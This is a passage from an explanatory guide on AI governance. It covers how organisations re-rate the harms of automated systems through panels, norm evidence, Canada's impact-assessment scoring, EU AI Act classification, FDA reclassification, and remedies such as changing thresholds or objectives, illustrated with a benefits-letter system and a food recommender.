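- Keep the mix the same at every review. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports that the mix of colours changes how similar two colours look, as well as what people call them, so comparing cases is no protection if the set keeps changing.
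- Don't correct the members between cases. Some of Lyu and colleagues' participants kept the narrower definition they had learnt from feedback after the feedback stopped.
- Remove names and later events from the files. Members who know that an old system ended in scandal will probably rate it higher.

Finding enough cases may be difficult. EU law does not require organisations to publish their impact assessments, as Kokoulina notes in *Challenges in Digital Compliance*, so a company may have only its own files. Canada's published assessments are one outside source. A company can also write short fictional cases, like the 66 that McGrath and Haslam used in *Harm Inflation* to measure how broadly people understand bullying, prejudice, trauma and mental disorder. Fictional cases have no known outcome to bias the panel, but they leave out the details that panel members often disagree about.

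### Microsoft's face analysis service

A company may have scientific and moral reasons for the same decision. On 21 June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw several functions from Azure Face, a service that other companies use to analyse pictures of faces. The functions inferred emotional state, gender, age, and features such as facial hair and makeup. New customers lost access that day, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft made an exception for controlled accessibility uses such as Seeing AI, its app that describes their surroundings to blind people.

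Microsoft said that experts disagree about what an emotion is, that inferences from faces may not hold across uses, regions and groups, and that this kind of software raises privacy concerns. It also warned that customers could misuse inferred attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

The EU later banned some of the same uses. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions at work and in education from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislators cited the weak scientific basis of these systems, their intrusiveness, and the power that employers and schools have over people.

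One way to separate the scientific doubts from the objections of principle is to imagine software that makes no mistakes:

| Reason | Who gave it | Would perfect accuracy remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree about what an emotion is | Microsoft | Yes, because nobody could call the software accurate without an agreed definition |
| Inferences may not hold across regions and groups | Microsoft and the EU | Yes |
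| The software intrudes on privacy | Microsoft and the EU | No, it would reveal more |
| Customers may use the results to discriminate | Microsoft | Only partly, because people can also discriminate on the basis of a correct inference |
| Employers and schools have power over the people analysed | The EU | No |

Gender inference comes close to a real version of this test. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that Microsoft's software misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. A follow-up audit in 2019 found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%. Microsoft withdrew the function in 2022, even though it had largely fixed the fault that the researchers measured. The remaining errors may have contributed to the decision, and so may the fact that a choice between "male" and "female" does not fit everyone, but poor accuracy alone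 can't explain it.

The EU's ban does not cover a shop that uses software to infer its customers' emotions from their faces. The scientific doubts cannot explain why the ban treats customers and staff differently, because the software is no more accurate on customers. An employer's greater power over its staff can explain it, since a customer can go to another shop more easily than an employee can find another job.

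It is less clear that Microsoft was responding to a change in norms. Scientists had doubted for years that faces reveal emotions reliably. A large review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett concluded in 2019 that the way people express anger, fear and other emotions varies substantially between cultures and situations. The company may have changed its mind about the evidence, how much the harm mattered, or both.

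A panel should record which kind of reason supports each rating. If a rating rests on scientific doubts, better evidence could justify lowering it. If it rests on an objection of principle, a more accurate model would not justify a lower rating and could make the harm worse.

### Ways to establish that a norm has changed

The members of a panel may mistake their own opinions, or last week's news, for a change in society. They need outside evidence, and each kind has a different weakness:

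| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A norm that binds everyone | It comes late |
| Professional standards | What informed practitioners accept, and why | Practitioners may protect their own interests |
| Repeated surveys | The size and direction of a change in public opinion | Many people may not know how the system works |
| Complaints | What people who have dealt with the system object to | Most people who object never complain |
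| Panels of affected people | Harms and reasons that outsiders overlook | A few members may not represent the rest |

Legislation can come late, as it did for emotion recognition. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, did not ban it at work or in schools. Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban with narrow exceptions, mainly for health. A company that sold emotion recognition to employers could have treated that opinion as evidence of a changing norm. If it instead waited for the Act's workplace ban to apply, it reacted more than three and a half years later.

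Professional bodies can act faster than legislators because they only have to persuade their own members. In 2021, for example, American kidney specialists recommended removing race from estimates of kidney function. Professional bodies also publish reasons for their standards, so a panel can check whether the facts or the values changed. Many systems, including most recommenders, are not covered by professional standards of this kind.

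Surveys can show a change only if the researchers ask the same question each time. Suppose 42% of 1,000 people say that shops should not promote sugary drinks, and two years later 48% of another 1,000 say so. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.42 × 0.58/1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52/1,000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The rise of 6 points is 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 250 people in each survey, the standard error would be 4.4 points, and the same rise could easily be due to chance. It also helps to ask about concrete cases, as McGrath and Haslam do. People may agree in both years that "companies should protect health" but change their minds about whether a shop may offer cola to a customer who has just bought glucose test strips.

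Complaints are poor evidence of how many people hold a norm, but their wording can reveal a new norm. A shop's customer who used to write "I don't like this drink" may now write "you shouldn't be offering this to my son". The shop would notice this change only if someone read the complaints as well as counting them.

Kokoulina notes that, under EU guidelines, impact assessments should start from the perspective of the people whose data an organisation uses rather than from its own interests. She calls the choice of what to protect a normative exercise and asks who is competent to make it. A panel of affected people is part of the answer. For the food shop, it could include people with diabetes, parents and customers on low incomes. Someone other than the shop should choose the members, who should see the facts about the recommender before giving an opinion. The members can explain why a harm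 matters, but 12 people cannot establish how common their view is, so the shop would still need a survey.

A binding law alone is enough to require a change. Otherwise, the panel should look for agreement between independent sources. A burst of complaints, a newspaper poll and an angry meeting may all follow from the same television programme. If a survey six months later still finds the shift in norms, the shift is more likely to last.

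### Disagreement between countries and groups

When norms differ between countries, as in PDPC's example of gaming advertisements, the simplest response is to rate the system separately in each country. An advertising system can then advertise games only in countries where people accept them.

Separate ratings don't work when countries share the same output, such as a video that anyone can watch. The company can then apply the strictest country's norm everywhere, which is easy to manage but lets one country decide what people in the others may see. It can instead follow its own values. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* calls for any departure from a company's core values to be deliberate and the reasons documented, and the same record would be useful when a company departs from local norms.

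Groups within a country disagree too, and averaging their ratings can hide a serious harm. Suppose 90% of customers rate the promotion of sugary drinks at level 1, while the 10% who have diabetes rate it at level 4. The average is 1.3, so the shop would keep the lowest rating. It should look at each group's ratings separately and give most weight to the people who would suffer the harm. Their rating doesn't automatically settle the decision, because they may be mistaken about what the recommender does, but the other 90% lose little if the shop takes the higher rating seriously.

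### When the majority is prejudiced

A norm can be widespread and still be wrong. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. If a property website had hidden homes from mixed couples then, a panel that followed public opinion would have given the harm a low severity rating.

The usual reply is that rights set a floor. The US Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage in 1967, although a year later Gallup still found only 20% approval. A panel can apply the same idea by rating the system twice, once for its effect on people's rights and once under current norms, and keeping the higher result:

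severity rating = max(rating based on rights, rating based on current norms)

If a hiring tool rejects older applicants because of their age, the panel might set the floor at level 3. Even if a survey then found that most people did not object to age discrimination, the panel could not lower the rating to level 1. It could still raise the rating to level 4 if norms changed.

The floor is less firm than the formula suggests, because people also disagree about rights. Kokoulina notes that EU authorities have not settled which rights an impact assessment must cover beyond privacy and data protection, and that the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm without defining harm. Courts also change their reading of rights as norms change, but they must publish their reasons and address earlier decisions, so removing a right is harder than shifting a majority in a poll. The panel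 should record which rights it used and the statutes or judgments they come from.

A floor also doesn't stop prejudice from raising a rating. Suppose most people in a country object when a streaming service recommends films about gay couples. If the panel treats their disapproval as harm, it will restrict the films and disadvantage gay viewers, whose rights count against the restriction. The panel can ask the objectors who suffers and how. A parent who reports that a child now drinks two litres of recommended cola a day has described a harm, but a viewer who simply dislikes other people watching films about gay couples has not described one.

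## Changing the rating and the controls that follow

Once reviewers have weighed the new evidence or the change in norms, they have to turn their conclusion into a rating, and the result depends heavily on the rating scheme. Canadian departments add up points, so a newly recognised harm can move a system to a higher level or add too few points to change it. In the EU, a system's legal category depends mainly on its purpose, so an organisation that decides a harm is more serious than it had thought cannot change the category on its own.

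### Re-scoring a system in Canada

In its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks 65 questions about a system's risks. The answers can add up to 169 points:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system in Level I (little or no impact). Level II (moderate impact) runs from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

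Suppose a department uses software to choose which recipients of a disability benefit must send in new medical evidence. At launch the system scores 40 points, or 23.7%, which is Level I. Researchers then find that repeated requests make some recipients' mental health worse. The department changes its answers about health, duration and reversibility, which raises the score to 48 points, or 28.4%, and moves the system to Level II.

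Another 41 questions ask about measures that reduce the risks, and these are worth up to 77 points. A department that scores at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, may deduct 15% from its risk score:

48 × 0.85 = 40.8 points, or 24.1%

With the deduction, the system is in Level I despite the new evidence. If the department already qualified for the deduction at launch, the system's score has risen from 34 points to 40.8 without changing its level. If the department qualifies for the first time at the re-review, the deduction cancels 7.2 of the 8 new points.

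The measures that earn the deduction cover consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and may have nothing to do with the new harm. A department could reach 62 points by removing names from its data, which would not help a recipient whom the letters make ill. It could even reach 62 with no points for consultations, which are worth only 10 of the 77. A department gets the full 15% deduction at 62 points and none at 61.

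Crediting each measure only against the harm it reduces would be more accurate. If the department halved the 8 new points by sending fewer letters, the score would be 44, or 26.0%, and the system would stay in Level II.

A total can also hide a single severe harm. A system that got the worst possible answer to every question about impact, and no points for anything else, would score 52 points, or 30.8%, which is Level II. No real system would score like this, but reviewers should still read the impact answers separately from the total. They can also set a minimum level for any grave and irreversible harm, similar to a floor based on rights.

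### Unknown answers and changed questions

The Secretariat's instruction to select the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown makes some sense for the first assessment, which departments complete when they begin to design a system and many answers don't exist yet. They complete the assessment again before launch. By a re-review, the system has been in use for months or years, so if an answer is still unknown, probably nobody has looked for it.

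The instruction can also leave disputed evidence out of the score. If some studies find that the letters harm people's health and others don't, the department could honestly answer that it doesn't know, and the score would stay at 40. It can avoid this by calculating the score twice, once with every unknown answer at its lowest value and once with every unknown answer at its highest. Suppose three unknown answers could add up to 4, 3 and 2 points. The true score is then between 40 and 49 points, or 23.7% and 29.0%, so the system could belong in either Level I or Level II. The department should apply the Level II controls until it knows more.

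The questionnaire also changes. A 2024 version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) describes how officials had revised the criteria and scoring algorithm since 2019. A system's level can therefore change because the questions have changed.

To separate the two effects, a department can first enter the old facts into the new questionnaire. Suppose a system scored 22% on the old version, the same facts score 27% on the new one, and the latest evidence brings the score to 31%. The questionnaire accounts for five points of the nine-point increase, and the system would have reached Level II without any new evidence. The department still has to meet the Level II requirements, but it should not tell the public that the system has become more harmful.

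### What each level requires

The main requirements in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, as they stood before the amendments of June 2025, were:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person decides | A person decides |
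| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses and proof that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

Under the Secretariat's May 2026 guidance, the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review at Level II and above. A department should check the amended directive for other details.

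When the benefits system moves to Level II, an outside expert has to examine it and the department has to publish at least a summary of the findings. The software can still decide by itself who gets a letter, because a person has to make the final decision only at Level III and above. Level III begins at 87 points, 39 more than the system's score. If the reviewers think the new health evidence calls for a caseworker to check each letter, they should recommend that check even though Level II doesn't require it.

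The pre-amendment directive required the expert review and any approval before a system went into production, but a re-rated system is already in use. The department therefore needs its own deadline for each new control and should introduce the quickest ones first. For the benefits system, it could tell recipients about the software and exempt people in hospital within a week, then give the expert three months for the review.

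According to the Secretariat, only a new assessment can change a system's level, so introducing the required controls does not. But some of those controls may earn mitigation points at the next assessment. The benefits system could then drop back to Level I because of measures that Level II required, and no longer have to keep them. A department can prevent this by basing the controls on the risk score before the mitigation deduction.

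### Why the EU category depends on purpose

The EU's AI Act distinguishes banned practices, high-risk systems, systems that carry a duty to inform people, and systems with minimal or no risk. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight.

Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others because their intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name) specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

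A bank might conclude that its marketing software does more harm than the software it uses to judge whether people can repay a loan. That conclusion wouldn't change the legal category of either system. The credit software would still be high-risk because Annex III lists its purpose, and the marketing software would still not be high-risk. The bank can choose stricter controls for its marketing software anyway.

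A provider's own assessment can, however, take a listed system out of the high-risk category. Under paragraph 3 of the provision, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
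- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It only prepares for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, such as someone's health, behaviour or performance at work.

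Article 6(4) requires a provider that relies on this exception to document its reasons before launch, register the system in an EU database and show its assessment to national authorities on request. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, simplified the registration but kept these duties.

Article 6(4) sets no date for reviewing the assessment. Suppose an employer uses software that converts CVs to a common format and flags missing sections. The provider treats this as a narrow procedural task. Two years later, recruiters have stopped reading the flagged CVs, so the software now influences who gets an interview. The provider's original reason no longer holds, although nobody has changed the code. A national authority that suspects a wrong classification can investigate and order the provider to comply, but the provider will usually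 be better placed to notice the change in use. It should state in the launch record how it expects recruiters to use the software, and check whether they still use it that way.

A new purpose can also bring an unlisted system into the high-risk category. The food shop's recommender is not on the Annex III list. If an insurer took over the model to price health cover, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III includes pricing for life and health insurance. Under the 2026 amendments, the shop would have to give the insurer technical documents, details of known limitations and access for testing, unless the shop had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

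### Adding a use to the list

Article 7 allows the European Commission to add, change or remove uses in Annex III by a delegated act, which is a rule made under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block the act within three months, or six if they extend the period. To add a use, the Commission has to establish two things:

1. The system is for use in one of the eight areas.
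2. It poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the uses already on the list.

For the second condition, Article 7 requires the Commission to consider the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data it processes, and the harm it has done or could do. The Commission also considers whether people can opt out of the result and whether anyone can easily correct or reverse it. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the test as a demonstrable risk comparable to the existing ones, "not merely technological novelty or public concern". Greater public concern about diabetes would therefore not be enough without evidence of harm.

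Strong evidence wouldn't be enough to add the food recommender, because none of the eight areas covers shopping or nutrition. The nearest is access to essential services. A system that decided whether someone could buy groceries at all might fit there, but the recommender only suggests products. The earlier rough calculation gave 11 extra cases of diabetes a year among two million customers. If the true number were 11,000, the recommender might meet the second condition, but the Commission still couldn't add it under Article 7.

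Adding a new area would first require amending the Act itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess the listed uses and the banned practices every year, but it has until 2 August 2028 to report on whether the Act needs new areas, and must then report every four years. It can propose an amendment sooner. The Parliament and the Council must then agree to any amendment, which took more than three years for the original Act and less than eight months for the 2026 amendments.

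The food recommender could still become illegal without ever being high-risk. Article 5 bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if it distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a recommender that deliberately pushed drinks on children who had shown signs of compulsive buying, but not one that merely recommended a popular drink.

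### What the Commission found in 2026

The European Commission published its first yearly assessment on 20 May 2026. It consulted the member states, collected 547 responses from companies, civil society and others, and examined 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. It proposed no changes to Annex III.

Many member states thought it too early to change the list, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. About 20% of respondents to the public consultation suggested new uses or areas. The Commission counted people who left the question blank as satisfied with the list, so support for keeping it unchanged may be weaker than it appears.

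Almost half the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30%, or roughly 1,100, needed closer examination. A third of these probably belonged to the areas in Annex III, and the existing list covered many of them.

When the Commission compared risks, it judged cameras that detect traffic offences less risky than the listed law enforcement systems, partly because traffic offences have milder consequences than crimes. It found little evidence of serious harm from software that people use to teach themselves. It also decided to monitor debt collection systems and several kinds of insurance that the list doesn't mention.

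AI companions and mental health chatbots posed a problem closer to the food recommender's. A member state and members of the public raised concerns about them. The Commission acknowledged that self-help chatbots could harm users' mental health, but found that most would not fit any listed use. Some may already come under other rules, for instance as medical devices or as systems that recognise emotions. The Commission will collect more evidence before it considers changing the list.

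The incident data can miss slow harms. The OECD's monitor gathers most of its cases from the media, which report single events such as a false arrest or a fake video, but not a customer's diabetes. The Commission also warned that the records are incomplete and often too brief to classify. A search of them could therefore find nothing even if the recommender had done considerable harm.

The Commission did find a gap in the list of banned practices, which did not cover AI that generates sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. The Parliament and the Council adopted a ban seven weeks later, on 8 July, citing "technological and societal developments" since the Act was passed. But they were already negotiating the amending regulation when the report came out, so seven weeks is a poor guide to how long a yearly assessment usually takes to have an effect.

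### New dates and systems already in use

The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components and other regulated products. The new bans on sexual images apply from 2 December 2026.

Many existing systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer, because the rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once someone significantly changes its design. A private company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it unchanged for ten years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The European Parliament and Council explain that the exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

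The exemption gives a provider a reason not to fix a harmful design, because a major correction could bring the system under the full rules. Reviewers should therefore consider the legal effect of a correction before anyone makes it, but the cost of compliance is a poor reason to let the harm continue.

Providers also need to know whether a borderline use is on the list. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which include practical examples, on 19 May. The guidelines are not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators and advise companies to check their procedures for classifying systems. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation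 to 23 July and has promised the final version by the end of the year. A company that classifies a system using the draft should plan to review the classification when the final text appears, since an example could change even if the system and the law do not.

### Reclassifying medical devices

Under American medical device law, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can change the rating of a whole type of product. The FDA puts devices in three classes. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires manufacturers to show that the particular device is safe and effective. For most Class II devices, manufacturers only have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and meet any special controls that the FDA sets for the type.

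In the United States, a new type of device with no equivalent on the market starts in Class III by default, even if it may turn out to be fairly safe. This rule can burden a harmless product, but it gives the manufacturer a reason to produce the missing evidence. Canada treats unknown answers the opposite way, so a department that finds the answer can only keep its score or raise it.

In a final order of 22 January 2020, the FDA moved some image-analysis software from Class III to Class II. The software marks parts of an image that a doctor should look at again. The order covers software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays. The FDA had proposed the change in June 2018.

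The FDA lowered the class in 2020 because it concluded that special controls could manage the risks, including false alarms, missed disease and use on unsuitable patients. Manufacturers have to describe their algorithms, show in tests that the software improves doctors' performance, and state its limits on the label. A missed cancer was no less severe than before, so a lower FDA class isn't the same as a lower severity rating on Singapore's matrix.

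The FDA can also raise a device's class. In January 2016, it moved surgical mesh for the vaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse from Class II to Class III, after reports of pain, infection and repeat operations. Manufacturers of mesh already on sale had 30 months to apply for approval. In April 2019, the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough. The new class therefore applied to existing products, unlike the EU's high-risk rules for most private systems. But the FDA had warned doctors about complications in 2008, more than ten years before sales ended.

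For types of device that were on the market before 1976, the law expressly allows the FDA to change a class based on new information. The FDA accepts that old data can count as new information if medical science has changed since it last considered them, but the information must still be valid scientific evidence. A similar rule would suit the food shop if researchers found a better way to analyse its existing sales records, but it would not cover a change in norms alone.

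The image-analysis software was a newer type, so the FDA used a separate provision for devices that had entered Class III by default. The 2020 order is a weaker example of a regulator changing its mind about a harm, because the starting class was cautious and the FDA relaxed it as evidence accumulated.

### Lowering a rating

An organisation that wrongly raises a rating wastes staff time, but if it wrongly lowers one, people may lose protection without knowing it. Canada's scoring does not reflect this difference, since a new assessment can move a system up or down by the same number of points. The EU requires more for removing a use from Annex III. The Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk, and that removing it would not reduce the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights under EU law.

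An organisation can apply both conditions to its own systems. Suppose the benefits system has reached Level III and caseworkers now check each of the 20,000 letters it proposes a year. After three years, no recipient has come to serious harm. That record reflects the caseworkers' checks as well as the software. If the caseworkers stopped 45 letters to people in a mental health crisis over those three years, the software alone would have sent about 15 such letters a year. Lowering the rating would remove the checks that helped produce the good record.

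If the caseworkers stopped none, the strength of this evidence depends on how many letters they checked. If they find no serious errors in n independent checks, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,500 checks the limit is 0.2%, which still allows up to 40 serious errors a year. After 60,000 checks it is 0.005%, or up to one a year. The calculation assumes that the caseworkers would have recognised an error, which the department can test by adding fictional cases that caseworkers ought to stop.

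The reviewers can then reverse the rule for when a remedy is worthwhile. If S is the yearly saving from lighter controls, H the extra yearly harm if the lower rating is wrong, and p the chance that it is wrong, a lower rating is worthwhile only when

p < S / H

If the department would save $60,000 a year in caseworkers' time and a mistake would cause $400,000 of harm, p has to be below 15%. If it would save only $10,000, p has to be below 2.5%. The department shouldn't use this comparison to trade away a legal right.

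A system close to a boundary could change level at every review. At 44 points, the benefits system is in Level II, but a slightly more favourable answer could put it in Level I, and the department might dismiss its expert one year and need another the next. An organisation that designs its own scheme can avoid this by setting a lower threshold for moving down than for moving up. For example, it could raise a system to Level II at 26% but return it to Level I only below 22%.

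The organisation should also remove controls gradually. The department could stop checking half the letters, chosen at random, and compare complaints and health problems between the two halves for six months. People known to be in crisis should keep the full check throughout. If the results are good, the department can reduce the checks to a random 5% and keep that sample permanently. At 20,000 letters a year, caseworkers would still see 1,000. If one in 200 letters were a serious mistake, they would expect to find about five in the first year, and the department could restore the full check.

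## Retuning, restricting or withdrawing the model

A higher severity rating leads to more testing and closer supervision, but the system keeps making the same decisions until somebody changes it. The ICO's draft guidance *What else do we need to consider?* (March 2026) gives three examples of corrective action: adjusting thresholds, retraining or updating the model, and adding human oversight. Possible actions range from showing a warning beside the output to switching the model off.

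### Remedies in order of how much they change

| Remedy | Example | When it can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and user controls | A sugar label beside each drink and a setting that hides sugary ones | People notice the warning and are free to act on it |
| Human checks | A caseworker reads each letter before it goes out | A person can see the mistake, and there are few enough cases to check |
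| New threshold | A lender refers more applications to staff | The model predicts the right thing, but one kind of mistake now seems worse |
| New objective | A shop ranks drinks by sugar as well as likely sales | The model is good at pursuing a goal that is too narrow |
| New inputs or labels | A hospital predicts illness instead of spending | The model predicts the wrong thing |
| Exclusion of some users or uses | A shop recommends no sugary drinks to children | The harm falls mainly on a group that the organisation can identify |
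| Withdrawal | Microsoft removes emotion recognition from its face service | No version of the system is acceptable |

Remedies lower in the table change more of the system, but they don't always take longer. The food shop could take just an afternoon to stop recommending sugary drinks to children, while new labels may require a year of data collection. If people could come to serious harm, the organisation should start with the fastest remedy and look for a narrower one afterwards.

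Warnings don't change the model, and they work only if customers act on them. Product labels had no overall effect in the Dutch online supermarket, so the food shop shouldn't rely on labels alone. A setting that hides sugary drinks helps only the customers who turn it on, unless the shop turns it on for everyone.

Human checks suit the benefits letters, because a caseworker can see that a recipient is in hospital, but they don't suit a million food recommendations a month. At ten seconds each, those checks would take about 2,800 hours, and a checker who saw cola recommendations one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

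A new threshold or objective won't fix a model that predicts the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's costs as a substitute for how ill the patient was. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software ranked Black patients too low. A lower threshold would have admitted more patients, but in the same wrong order. When the researchers and the manufacturer had the software predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

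Excluding a group works only if the organisation can recognise its members. A child who shops through a parent's account will still see recommendations meant for adults. Exclusion can also deprive people of something useful. If a lender refuses all loans to poor applicants to protect them from bad loans, it also denies them loans that would have helped them.

Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* advises organisations to consider alternatives without AI when the cost of using AI ethically exceeds the expected benefits. For the food shop, the alternative is a fixed list of popular products. Withdrawal is harder when people depend on a system. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, with GPT-5. So many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

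### Moving a threshold

Many systems calculate a probability and act when it exceeds a threshold. Suppose a lender's software estimates the chance that an applicant won't be able to repay, and refers the riskiest applications to staff for review. A false alarm delays someone who could have repaid, while a miss can leave someone with a debt they can't pay.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the predicted probability that the applicant will be unable to repay. Referring the application has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the applicant could have repaid. Approving it without a check has an expected cost of p × M. The lender should refer the application when

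p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. If the lender then decides that unpayable debt is twice as harmful as it had thought, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 8) = 0.11, even though the software's predictions are the same.

The earlier rule for remedies, p > m/h, follows the same reasoning. The organisation incurs m whether or not the concern is true, so the loss from a false alarm is m and the loss from a miss is h − m. With these values, the new formula also gives m/h.

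The lower threshold catches more of the bad loans but also delays more people for no reason. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications:

| Predicted probability | Applications | Could not repay | Could repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.20 | 1,000 | 350 | 650 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 1,500 | 225 | 1,275 |
| Below 0.11 | 7,500 | 300 | 7,200 |

With the threshold at 0.20, staff examine 1,000 applications, of which 650 are false alarms. At 0.11, they examine 2,500, of which 1,925 are false alarms. The lower threshold lets the lender catch another 225 people who could not repay, with between five and six additional false alarms for each. That is worthwhile if a miss is eight times as bad as a false alarm, but it would have been a mistake at the old ratio of four.

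The calculation assumes that staff can handle two and a half times as many applications. If they can't, they will probably rush, and the lender may miss some cases it used to catch. The lender then has to hire more people, simplify the check or accept a higher threshold.

The rule also needs a calibrated model, meaning that about 15% of applicants given a probability of 0.15 are unable to repay. The lender can check this by sorting past applications into bands of predicted probability and comparing the predictions in each band with what happened. It should repeat the check for separate groups of applicants. If 25% of self-employed applicants with a probability of 0.15 fail to repay, the same threshold protects them less than other people.

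False alarms are a much bigger problem when the harm is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 700 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among a million users, a detector that found 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and almost 10,000 by mistake. A flag from such a detector could reasonably trigger a gentler reply or a helpline number, but it would be a poor reason to close an account.

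### Changing the objective of the food recommender

No threshold would solve the food shop's problem, because the shop wants to sell something to everyone and only has to decide what to show first. At launch it ranks products by the probability that the customer will buy them. To take health into account, it can subtract a penalty for sugar:

score = purchase probability − 0.0015 × grams of sugar

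| Drink | Purchase probability | Sugar | Penalty | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cola | 0.10 | 35 g | 0.0525 | 0.0475 |
| Reduced-sugar drink | 0.08 | 10 g | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Water | 0.07 | 0 g | 0 | 0.07 |

The order is now reversed, with water first and cola last. Any penalty above 0.001 per gram gives this order, and any penalty below 0.0008 leaves the original order unchanged.

However, the new formula has a serious weakness. It still ranks cola first for any customer whose chance of buying it is above 12.25%, because 0.1225 − 0.0525 = 0.07. These customers already drink the most cola, so the shop would protect occasional drinkers but not the heaviest ones.

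Part of the problem is that the penalty is the same whether or not the customer is likely to buy the drink, although the sugar does harm only if somebody drinks it. A better formula applies the penalty to the sale:

score = purchase probability × (profit − harm per gram × grams of sugar)

With a profit of $1 a drink and harm of 1.5 cents a gram, cola again scores 0.0475, the reduced-sugar drink 0.068 and water 0.07. For a customer with a 30% chance of buying cola, cola scores 0.14 instead of the 0.25 that the first formula gives. That is still twice the score for water, so the shop also needs a limit on sugary drinks, such as one per page, that applies however likely the customer is to buy them.

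### Who sets the penalty

If the shop leaves the penalty to the engineers who run the recommender, they may choose the largest value that doesn't noticeably reduce sales. That choice would be based on profit rather than on how harmful sugar is. The people who re-rated the system should set the penalty from their estimate of harm, and the engineers should work out how to apply it.

By the earlier estimates, the recommender adds 4.8 million sugary drinks and about 11 cases of diabetes a year among two million customers, or one case for every 440,000 drinks. If the reviewers value preventing a case at $200,000, the harm is roughly 46 cents a drink, or 1.3 cents per gram of sugar for cola. The range of 7 to 16 cases gives 0.8 to 1.9 cents per gram. The reduced-sugar drink ranks above cola throughout that range, but water ranks first only if the harm is above 1.25 cents. The evidence therefore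 supports demoting cola more firmly than it supports promoting water.

Some customers will object that their diet is none of the shop's business. The usual reply is that the recommender already influences them, since something has to appear at the top of the page, and that anyone can still search for cola and buy it. This only partly answers the objection, because ranking by sugar instead of purchase probability puts somebody else's view of what is good for customers ahead of what they choose. The objection is strongest for adults who know what they are buying, and weakest for children or where the recommender itself has led people to drink more sugary drinks.

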